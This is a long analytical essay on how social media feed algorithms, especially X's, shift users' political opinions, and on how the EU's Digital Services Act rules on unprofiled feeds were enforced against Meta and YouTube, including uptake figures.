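The null result from turning the algorithm off is the more secure of the two, because it comes from a sample three times as large. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.06 s.d., which allows for a reversal of at most about a quarter of a 0.12 s.d. shift. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. When a small experiment reaches significance, luck has often inflated its estimate, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.12. If it were 0.04, at the bottom of its interval, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 1.2, and the asymmetry could easily be chance.

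The plan that the researchers registered in advance raises a related doubt. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, describes an experiment with one group on the algorithmic feed and one on the chronological feed. The public description doesn't mention dividing people by the feed they started on. Without that division, the result would have been roughly

$$0.24 \times 0.124 - 0.76 \times 0.017 \approx 0.02 \text{ s.d.}$$

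with a margin of error of about 0.04, which is no detectable effect. The headline therefore depends on the division. There are good reasons to make it, because starting to use an algorithm and giving one up are different experiences. But if the researchers decided on it after seeing the data, the P values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Widmer told PsyPost that they hadn't expected such a one-sided result, and the University of St. Gallen called it "very surprising at first", so it was probably not the hypothesis they set out to test.

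The researchers also asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so participants' opinions on these subjects in July are unknown. The "shift" is therefore a difference between groups that random assignment should have made alike. The groups did match on the traits measured in the first survey, including party feeling, but asking for these opinions in July too would have made the estimates more precise and shown whether individuals changed their minds.

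### People who choose the chronological feed

Random assignment makes people comparable only within each starting group. The algorithmic feed was the default in 2023, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. Those 1,206 people may react differently from the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The chronological users were slightly older, more often white (82% versus 77%) and more often college-educated (63% versus 56%). They also used X more and were more likely to use it for hard news.

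X's algorithm may change the opinions of people who normally avoid it but have never had much effect on people who stay with it. If so, turning it off left the second group's opinions unchanged because there was little to undo.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they reweighted each starting group to resemble the other in age, education and other characteristics, and the results held. Second, they used all their data on each participant to predict that person's starting feed. If the asymmetry came from the kind of people who choose the chronological feed, the algorithm should have had a larger effect on participants predicted to start on that feed, whichever feed they had actually started on, but it did not.

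Neither test covers traits that nobody measured. The researchers mention a desire for control, which could lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also to react more strongly to losing that feed. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern about personality and firm political convictions in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All four outside experts quoted there thought well of the research, and two called it among the most solid experimental evidence on the subject so far.

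The people who started on the chronological feed weren't necessarily new to the algorithm either. Twitter introduced it in 2016, so many of them had probably used it for years before switching it off. If its influence always lasted, they would still have been influenced by it in July 2023, and turning it back on should have had little further effect. The earlier influence may have faded, or the 2023 algorithm may have shifted their opinions in a direction the older one hadn't. The experiment therefore tests returning to an algorithm as much as using one for the first time. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that it doesn't tell us how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

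No one seems to have published a repeat of the switching-on experiment. The closest study is *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), in which people spent a week on each of X's feeds. Their attitudes changed less than their behaviour, but these were attitudes about the platform and the news they got there, and the switching-on experiment lasted seven weeks.

### X has changed since 2023

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. The algorithm favored right-wing content before either event. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment in which the company kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries it covered, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. A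 survey of those accounts' owners might have shown how years without personalization affect people's opinions, but the study measured only the reach of posts.

The tilt may have grown since the 2023 experiment. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic analysed engagement with prominent political accounts late in the 2024 US election campaign. After Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts. Right-leaning accounts in general also gained visibility over progressive ones. There was an assassination attempt on Trump the same day as the endorsement, so some of the extra attention would have come without any change to the algorithm.

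A newer study compared the two feeds of 715 American users and asked them about their personal values, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The "For you" feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' own values, especially for users on the left. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, says this is likely because people reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm counts the replies as engagement. The 2023 data show a similar pattern. For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, while for Republicans and independents it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Yet the Democrats were the ones whose opinions did not change. Greater exposure to the other side's posts therefore poorly predicts whose opinions will change,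 and the newer study doesn't show whether today's algorithm still moves anyone to the right.

Grok now orders the "Following" tab by default, so someone who only changes tabs, as the 1,841 did, may get a second personalized feed.

### Preventing influence and reversing it

The experiment on X tested whether a chronological feed prevents the algorithm's influence and whether it reverses that influence. The 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed avoided the shift in opinion of 0.12 standard deviations that the algorithm apparently caused in the 580 who turned it on. Among the 1,841 who turned the algorithm off after using it, opinions did not measurably change in seven weeks.

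As on Facebook, the null result only limits how fast any influence can be fading. Suppose the algorithm had shifted long-term users' opinions by 0.12 s.d. by the time they left it. The experiment could have missed a reversal of up to about 0.03 s.d., so the shift can't have been fading by much more than 15% a month. At that rate, about a seventh of it would remain after a year. The real rate could be lower, or even zero. Zhuravskaya says the experiment wasn't designed to measure very long-term effects and that the researchers can't claim to know how long this one lasts.

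If the algorithm's influence persists through the follow list, some unpersonalized options can reverse more of it than others. A chronological feed still shows posts from every account that the user found through the algorithm and followed. A popularity feed like TikTok's ignores the follow list, so it would cut those accounts off, at least until the user opened the separate feed of people she follows. A platform could also record which accounts a user first met through a recommendation and offer to remove them when she turns personalization off. She might decline because she may like those accounts by then.

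Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who deactivated their accounts in experiments sometimes changed politically because they lost their follow lists. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In the 2020 election study, deactivation reduced net support for Trump in people's reported votes, though the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. But deactivation removes more than the follow list, so its other effects could also explain these changes.

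A longer experiment could directly test whether the accounts people follow while using the algorithm sustain its influence after they turn it off. Researchers would have users of the chronological feed turn the algorithm on for seven weeks and then switch back. Half would keep the accounts they had followed during those weeks, and the other half would have their old follow lists restored. If only the second half drifted back to their earlier opinions, the follow list would be sustaining the influence, and a reset button would be worth building. If neither half drifted back, the feed would have changed the people themselves, and no setting could undo that.

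## Is personalization the part of a feed that influences people?

When a user turns off X's algorithm, X stops personalizing her feed to what it predicts she will like, and it also stops ranking posts by the likes and replies it expects them to get. People still write the same posts, because most of their audience still uses the algorithm.

Tailoring, the goal and the supply are separate parts of a feed, and each could influence a user. Tailoring means choosing different posts for different people. The goal is the score that the ranking is designed to raise, such as expected likes and replies. The supply is the posts available to show, including those that creators wrote to do well under the usual ranking.

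| Option | Tailoring | Goal | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Remains only through the follow list | Gone, since the newest post comes first | Unchanged |
| Popularity feed | Remains only by region and language | Remains, but for the whole audience at once | Unchanged |
| Random feed | Gone | Gone, if every post has an equal chance | Unchanged |

Kalra's random feed in India kept some of the goal, because it still matched posts to tastes near the average.

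### Changing the goal and keeping the algorithm

If personalization accounted for all of a feed's influence, changing the feed's ranking goal would make little difference as long as the feed stayed personalized. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that bears on this. Its participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer in the summer of 2024. A browser extension reordered each person's "For you" feed before it appeared on the screen.

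A language model scored every political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about 11% of participants' feeds at the start.

The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of about half the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of about half. After three days without changes and seven days with them, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100.

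| | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | −91% | +2.1 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each interval comes close to zero, so neither result is very secure alone, but together they are stronger evidence because chance would produce both in the predicted directions only about 3 times in 10,000. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

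X's algorithm was still choosing posts for each person. In the first experiment, the extension then applied the same rule to everyone, and that was enough to make people feel warmer toward the other party. But participants rated the other party only a day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. The effect on anger and sadness did fade. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reported less of both while scrolling, but there was no clear difference in the survey afterwards.

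*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new goals for much longer, using a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 people. About 2,700 kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate or curious posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that both parties' supporters would probably value. The last added news from a politically mixed set of reliable outlets.

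Affective polarization fell by 0.027 s.d. when the results for all five alternative rankings were pooled. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they became cooler towards their own. Only two of the rankings had clear effects individually. The one that also moved outrage down reduced polarization by 0.042 s.d., and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044 s.d. The added news matched each user's interests, so that ranking reduced polarization while using more personalization.

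These effects are small, and the pooled effect, one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, only just reached significance. The study shows that changing a feed's goal for six months can slightly affect people even when the feed is still personalized. It doesn't show that a better goal works where a chronological feed fails, because Facebook's chronological experiment had a margin of error of roughly 0.03 s.d. and could easily have missed a reduction of this size.

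Companies might worry that such rankings drive users away. Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with added news and posts that defied stereotypes.

### What people react to and what they say they want

Engagement can be a poor guide to what users value, and a feed could instead rank posts by what users say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Milli and colleagues, compares the two approaches. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet.

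The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 s.d.). Readers said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17 s.d.). They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 s.d.), although across all topics they very slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

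That comparison changes both the tailoring and the goal, so it can't separate their effects. A second comparison comes closer. For each user, Milli and colleagues took the same twenty or so tweets and built a new feed from the ten she said she most wanted. This feed fit her at least as closely as the algorithm's did, but it contained less anger and partisanship. Much of the anger on Twitter therefore came from ranking by reactions, which a personalized feed doesn't require.

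The new feed had a bias too. It was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's. Ranking by a goal that users would endorse can therefore leave a feed's political influence roughly unchanged. However, the new ranking had little room to change the feed, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from and the old algorithm had picked half of them.

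*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned in the last section, found that posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts the algorithm favoured tended to conflict slightly with them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched them much less closely, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, since only 149 people supplied any likes, reposts or replies to analyse.

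Based on these figures, a user's choices of whom to follow reflect her values better than the algorithm's choices do, even if earlier recommendations influenced some of her choices.

### Posts written for everyone else's feed

Posts written to do well in the algorithmic feed also reach people who have opted out of it, and an experiment on individuals can't detect this influence. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the average outcome for people who have feed $a$ while nearly everybody else has feed $b$, and write $r$ for the ranked feed and $c$ for the chronological one. The full effect of ranking is the difference between a world where everyone has it and a world where nobody does:

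$$Y(r,r) - Y(c,c) = \underbrace{[Y(r,r) - Y(c,r)]}_{\text{what the experiment measures}} + \underbrace{[Y(c,r) - Y(c,c)]}_{\text{what still reaches people who opt out}}$$

Suppose 20% of posts would be outrage if nobody had a ranked feed. Because most people do have one, creators write more outrage, and it rises to 30% of all posts. Ranking favors the angriest posts, so outrage makes up 45% of a ranked feed. If researchers move a few thousand people to a chronological feed that shows a representative sample of posts, outrage falls from 45% to 30% of what those people see, and the researchers measure an effect of 15 percentage points. The full effect is 25 points, but the comparison misses the 10 points that come from creators writing more outrage, because that increase reaches both groups.

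Munger makes this objection to the 2020 election studies in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*. He thinks the audience's feedback to producers has by far the largest effect on social media, and that looking for effects on individual users is a habit left over from research on broadcasting. He doesn't measure that feedback, though, and he accepts the studies' finding that the algorithm reduced political content. *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (squidgetx, 2023) raises the same problem with a social media company's own test. The company turned off ranking for a small group for a few weeks and reported that they used the platform less, but the ranking had already been influencing what people posted for years.

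There is some evidence that creators do respond. In January 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) reports that negative political messaging increased in Poland and that the head of BuzzFeed complained that the change was boosting junk and divisive content. A Facebook spokesman told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed, which may be true but doesn't address the complaint about what publishers and parties had begun to write.

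Newspapers offer a better test because they often print an article under one headline and post it online under another. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched print and online headlines from eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. The online headlines were more negative and used more partisan language. After Facebook announced on 19 July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, the online headlines moved closer to the print ones in political slant, but the gap in negativity stayed the same.

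Shen also built a model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm, and estimates that about 90% of the extra slant online would disappear if the algorithm stopped favouring it. That estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption that newspapers add slant online only to gain visibility. The shift in July 2022 is more direct evidence, but it is a single change at a single date, and anything else that affected how newspapers wrote headlines around then could also explain it. If Facebook did cause it, the effect reached well beyond Facebook, because the headlines also appeared on the newspapers' own websites.

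The supply effect can also benefit people who opt out. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models creators who put in effort only if it earns them attention. In the model, if the algorithm shows each viewer posts on her favourite subject regardless of quality, creators stop making an effort and quality collapses. A chronological feed also ignores quality, so if most people used one, creators would have more reason to post often than to post well. Someone who uses a chronological feed now may therefore see better posts than she would if everyone used one.

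To measure any of this, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole country or language community and wait for creators there to notice.

### One tilt for everyone, or a different feed for each person

Experiments that keep the algorithm suggest that the goal matters, but they don't show that tailoring is harmless. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site that can vary the two separately. Readers see ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They click on one and can then like or share it. Each click raises the article's popularity by

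$$(1 + \eta h)(1 - \lambda d)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the reader also likes or shares the article and 0 otherwise. The site keeps separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers, and $d$ is 1 when the click comes from outside the group whose ranking is being updated. So $\eta$ is the reward for engagement and $\lambda$ is the degree of tailoring. With $\lambda = 0$ everybody sees the same list, and with $\lambda = 1$ each group's list depends only on its own members.

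The researchers first measured how 432 people behaved. Readers preferred articles from their own side, and those at the political extremes liked or shared about half of what they opened, while others did so with 30 to 40%. With $\eta$ at 100, a click adds about 50 points on average if the reader is extreme and about 36 if the reader is moderate. Each step up the list made a click 9% more likely, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one at the bottom.

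In simulations using these figures, personalization alone separated what the two sides read more than rewarding engagement alone did, on all four topics tested. The researchers then recruited 1,534 people and compared a shared list that counted only clicks with a fully personalized list that heavily rewarded likes and shares. Clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side were about 20% higher on the personalized list. Centrist articles averaged between second and third place on the shared list. On the personalized list for right-leaning readers, far-right articles averaged about third.

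This is evidence that an unpersonalized popularity feed can make what people read more moderate. But the live experiment changed both the personalization and the feed's goal, so only the simulations separate their effects. Nobody measured whether readers' opinions changed.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a similar result for beliefs. In the study, 1,000 Americans stated their views on six topics, read feeds of three short posts, and stated their views again. They ended up more polarized and less accurate after reading posts that their own political side had approved of than after any other selection, including the posts with the most engagement overall. They also rated the posts their side had approved of as more insightful. However, the overall ranking counted reactions of any kind, including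 downvotes, while the personalized one counted approval, so in this study too, the ranking's goal changed along with the personalization.

Evidence from X suggests that its algorithm pushed users in a common direction. It showed supporters of both parties more conservative posts, and the opinions that changed shifted to the right. If the algorithm had only given people more of what they already liked, it should have pushed each party's supporters further towards their own side.

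Personalization could still do harm that a tilt shared by all users doesn't, by showing more of a message to the people most open to it. Suppose one in ten users is receptive, and each post hostile to the other party cools a receptive user's feelings towards that party by 0.1 points, compared with 0.01 for everyone else. If everyone sees ten of these posts, receptive users cool by 1 point and the average change across all users is 0.19. If the feed instead shows receptive users 55 each and everyone else 5, the average number seen is still ten, but receptive users cool by 5.5 points and the average change triples to about 0.6.

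The example depends on the feed identifying people who are open to persuasion. In practice it finds people who click, many of whom may already agree. The algorithm Kalra studied in India sent the most toxic posts to users who had a settled taste for them, and removing those posts didn't measurably change their politics. Piccardi and colleagues looked for groups that hostile posts affected more than others and found none, although their samples were too small to rule out moderate differences.

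Their experiment does provide weak evidence that matching matters. The hostile posts they added came from the participant's own political side, and increasing exposure by 23% cooled feelings about as much as cutting it by 91% warmed them. However, the intervals are wide, and the extension may have put the added posts in more noticeable positions. Experiments with AI systems have more directly tested a separate question, whether a message written for one particular person persuades better than a generic one.

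On present evidence, the feed's goal probably matters more for how hostile the average user feels, while personalization matters more for what each person reads and who sees the most hostile posts. In the example, switching everyone to a popularity feed would cut the receptive user's exposure from 55 hostile posts to 10 and double everyone else's.

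## How many people choose the unpersonalized option, and what stands in their way?

An unpersonalized feed can change what people see only if they switch to it and stay there, and most don't. Twitter said in 2016 that about 2% of users had opted out of its ranked timeline. In the 2023 experiment on X, 24% of participants said they were already using the chronological feed when they joined the study. People might stay on a personalized feed because they like it, have never thought about it, or find that the company has made it awkward to leave. EU law deals mainly with the third reason.

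### What the law requires

The relevant duties are in three articles of the Digital Services Act. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, explains how they work together in its complaint about YouTube, *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026).

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 27 covers online platforms more generally. If a platform has several ways of ranking what users see, it must let them choose one and change their choice at any time. The control has to be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the ranking happens. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices,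 such as repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made.

These articles don't make the unprofiled version the default, so a company can comply while nearly everybody stays on the personalized feed. They also don't specify whether a user's choice must persist after the user closes the app. Fabbri notes in *Ineffective by design* that the Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, has issued no official interpretation of the accessibility rule. A Dutch court interpreted the rule before the Commission did.

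### A choice that reset itself

Meta has offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. The Dutch digital rights organization Bits of Freedom sued the company because it thought Meta had made these feeds too hard to use. Its summary of the case, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), describes how users reached them. On Instagram's Android app, they had to tap the Instagram logo, which gave no sign that it led to other feeds. On iPhones, a small downward arrow next to "For you" opened the menu. Facebook kept its version in a separate menu under the name "Feeds", without explaining what that meant.

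Users who found the unpersonalized option couldn't keep it on. When they closed and reopened the app, the profiled feed was back. The order of comments also reset each time they opened a new post. To read direct messages or see activity notifications, they first had to return to the profiled feed.

Under this design, someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to make the same choice about 3,650 times a year, not counting trips to her messages. If she didn't make it on three visits out of ten, Meta would still use profiling to choose her posts on those visits, even though she had decided against it.

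Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, and Bits of Freedom went to court in September, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October. According to Fabbri, Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have lapsed before the changes were finished. Bits of Freedom replied that X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered such choices, and that Instagram's website showed the option directly.

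The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. The judge reasoned that users select the unprofiled feed deliberately but do not deliberately give it up by moving to another part of the app, so resetting the feed when they move overrides their choice. According to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, the judge found that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue", which made the reset a forbidden "dark pattern" under Article 25. The judge also found that several parts of the apps broke the accessibility rule in Article 27. Meta had two weeks to make users' choices last and the option easier to find, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

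The order didn't cover the functions missing from the unpersonalized version. Bits of Freedom (2025) had complained that people who switched lost direct access to their messages, and Fabbri lists this among the arguments that the court accepted. But the appeal judges later pointed out that Bits of Freedom had never asked for an order about it. So a platform might still be able to make its unpersonalized version less useful in other ways, as long as users can find it and the setting lasts. The order still reduces the harm, because users who leave the chronological feed to read a message now return to that feed afterwards.

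### The changes of January 2026

Meta asked for more time, saying it had to alter core parts of both apps, test the changes and get Apple and Google to approve them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk, and on 28 October it suspended the order until 31 December (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). The election was the next day, so people voted before Meta had to change anything.

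Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the first ruling. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) reported that people could switch to a chronological feed of accounts they follow and stay on it. About 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems. Bits of Freedom puts the number of Dutch users at about 9.9 million on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram, so 4% would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

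Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law one working day before the appeal hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). It still disagreed with the finding and said it would contest it in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and further delay would add no penalty under this order.

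The appeal judges rejected one of Bits of Freedom's complaints about design, that many iPhone users wouldn't realize the small arrow next to "For you" led to another feed. The judges replied that the arrow is a common symbol for a menu, so users could plausibly work out how to switch. People who look for a menu will probably recognize the arrow, but that doesn't help people who don't know there is another feed to look for.

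Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in late August, says that Meta now appears to comply with all of the orders. By then Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was pending. That court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reconsider the facts. Fabbri expects that a win for Meta could bring back the old design, while a loss could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read the law.

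The order applies only in the Netherlands. Meta has argued that the Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should handle the matter. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site, the government told parliament that the ruling doesn't create a stricter national rule and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

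Bits of Freedom took months to check whether Meta had obeyed the order. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen to see which worked best. When a tester saw the old design, she couldn't tell whether she was in a test group, had run into a bug, or had found a breach of the order.

### YouTube's blank page

EDRi complained about YouTube to the Belgian regulator in March 2026. YouTube users can get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their watch history, which many people want to keep so they can find videos they have seen before. In February 2026, EDRi counted at least five steps to turn it off on the website and seven in the Android app. There was no mention of an unprofiled option on any of the screens, but there was a warning that turning off history might limit personalized features across Google's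 services.

Once she turns history off, she sees the nearly empty home page described at the start, with a permanent prompt to turn history back on, which takes two clicks. YouTube also calls the setting "paused", which makes it sound temporary.

EDRi argues that the blank page itself breaks Article 38. The law requires an unprofiled option for each recommender system, and YouTube's home page has a recommender system but no unprofiled recommendations. YouTube could fill the page with popular videos, as TikTok does with its main feed. A blank page may still protect some people better, because it removes the home page's influence instead of replacing it with that of popular videos. But few people are likely to choose it, and those who want recommendations without profiling can't get them on the home page.

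These arguments come from a complainant and don't show how many people tried to switch and gave up. EDRi cited a Commission study of manipulative designs in which average users made inconsistent choices 47% of the time and vulnerable users 51%. If those figures carry over to feeds, confusing menus would affect average users almost as much as vulnerable ones.

### What auditors checked

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the public versions of the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. It found that the auditors mostly checked that a control existed, without studying whether people understood it or noticed any difference after using it.

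EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram, concluded that the option to change feeds was "directly and easily accessible", as Article 27 requires. In October 2025, the Amsterdam court found that several parts of the same apps didn't meet that standard. The audits covered the period up to June 2024, so Meta may have changed the design before the ruling. But auditors who know what to look for will also find a hidden menu more easily than ordinary users will.

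TikTok's auditors at KPMG admitted that they couldn't establish whether switching options had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones despite similar difficulties. If regulators accept these conclusions without question, a platform benefits from having auditors who express fewer doubts.

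An auditor can confirm that an unprofiled mode exists but may not be able to tell whether profiling has stopped. The company might, for example, discard a user's watch history but still use her recent searches. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the system responds. To test a popularity feed this way, an auditor could create four accounts in the same town and turn personalization off on all of them. Two would watch only gardening videos for a week, and the other two only political quarrels. If the gardening accounts' feeds resembled each other more than they resembled the quarrel accounts' feeds, the platform would still be using past behaviour. Each group needs at least two accounts because feeds can also differ by chance, and an actual audit would need many more.

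However, simulated accounts can't show whether real people find the setting. An auditor could test this cheaply by asking a few hundred users to turn personalization off and recording how many succeed.

### The uptake figures

The lowest figure is from 2016, when Twitter had just introduced a timeline that ranked tweets. Twitter reported in its first-quarter results that about 2% of users with the new timeline had opted out, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said it was less than 2%. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that some users might not have noticed the change or known that they could reverse it. Users had also had only a few months to opt out.

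*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) used data from inside Twitter to study four algorithmic features, including the ranked timeline, that users received by default. Between 1% and 10% of users opted out of each feature. The paper doesn't give the exact shares.

The highest is from the experiment on X. Gauthier and colleagues asked people which feed they were using before assigning them to one.

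| When | Who counted | What counted as choosing it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Twitter users who had received the new ranked timeline | Opting out | About 2% |
| Published in 2022 | Twitter users in company experiments who got a feature by default | Opting out of that feature | 1–10% |
| July 2023 | US survey panel members who used X at least several times a month | Saying they used the chronological feed | 24% |

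The difference between 2% and 24%, seven years apart, may overstate how much uptake grew. The 2% is a company's count of opt-outs, while the 24% is based on what people told a survey. The 24% also leaves out people who seldom open the app and probably seldom change its settings. If, for example, half of all users opened X less than several times a month, and only 2% of that half used the chronological feed, the share among all users would be 13%. By 2023, people could also switch by choosing a tab on the main screen, which may have raised uptake.

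None of these figures measures how much time people spend on the unpersonalized feed. For example, on an app that resets the choice, 10% of users might have ever tried the option and 4% might use it every week, while the unpersonalized feed accounts for 2% of the time people spend on feeds. We would need the 2% figure to estimate how much influence the option prevents, but a company that wanted to look good could quote the 10% instead.

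All the figures also come from one platform. The first predates the EU duty, and the last covers Americans, whom the duty doesn't protect. In August 2025, two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission was looking for contractors to help it understand how users interact with recommender systems. According to Fabbri, one of its questions was how often users switch to an unprofiled option.

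### Satisfied, obstructed or indifferent

Companies can argue that low uptake shows satisfaction. When Twitter published the 2% figure, it noted that people were tweeting, replying and liking more, and called this a sign that ranking improved their experience. Better evidence for that view comes from people who lost their ranked feeds. Those on Facebook's chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform, and those shown random posts on the Indian app spent about a third less. Twitter users who rated individual tweets in 2023 also slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, though not its political tweets.

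More engagement may not mean more satisfaction, and a feed that has changed someone's tastes may suit her very well by the time anyone asks whether she is satisfied with it.

The Meta and YouTube cases support the view that people would leave the personalized option if it were easier. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because X showed its two tabs side by side in 2023 and three quarters of active users in the study were still on the algorithmic one.

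Many people may have no strong preference. Milli and colleagues cite earlier research in which most users left the default settings alone. The X experiment also suggests that many people would accept either feed. Of those who had to give up the algorithm for seven weeks, 78.9% said they used X no less than before, compared with 80.5% of those who kept it, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on wellbeing. This is only modest evidence of indifference, because participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed and self-reported use is less reliable than Facebook's logs.

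If many users are indifferent, the default affects how many use the unpersonalized feed more than the availability of the option does. Suppose that 10% of users want an unpersonalized feed enough to look for it, 20% want a personalized feed just as much, and the other 70% keep whatever they get. When the personalized feed is the default, 10% of people use the unpersonalized one. When the unpersonalized feed is the default, 80% do. Preferences are the same in both cases, so a figure of 10% doesn't show that the other 90% chose personalization.

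The Dutch ruling created a useful test of the obstruction explanation because, from January 2026, Meta had to remember users' choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in Belgium or Germany. If the share of Dutch users on the chronological feed then rose well above the share in neighbouring countries, the old design had been keeping people off that feed. If the Dutch share hardly changed, most people were satisfied or indifferent. Bits of Freedom's August 2026 account covers whether Meta complied but gives no figure for how many people switched.

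A platform could distinguish satisfaction from indifference by asking new users to pick a feed on their first day, with neither option preselected, and asking again after they had tried both for a few weeks. People who prefer personalization would still pick it. The first choice would also record what users wanted before the feed could change their preferences.

### Who switches

In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people on the chronological feed didn't differ much from those on the algorithmic feed. One of the larger gaps was in college education, which 63% of the chronological group had, compared with 56% of the algorithmic group.

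These percentages describe people who had already chosen a feed. Since 24% of participants were on the chronological feed, we can estimate that about 26% of people with a college education choose it, compared with 21% of people without. Education therefore makes only a modest difference, and most people in both groups stay with the default.

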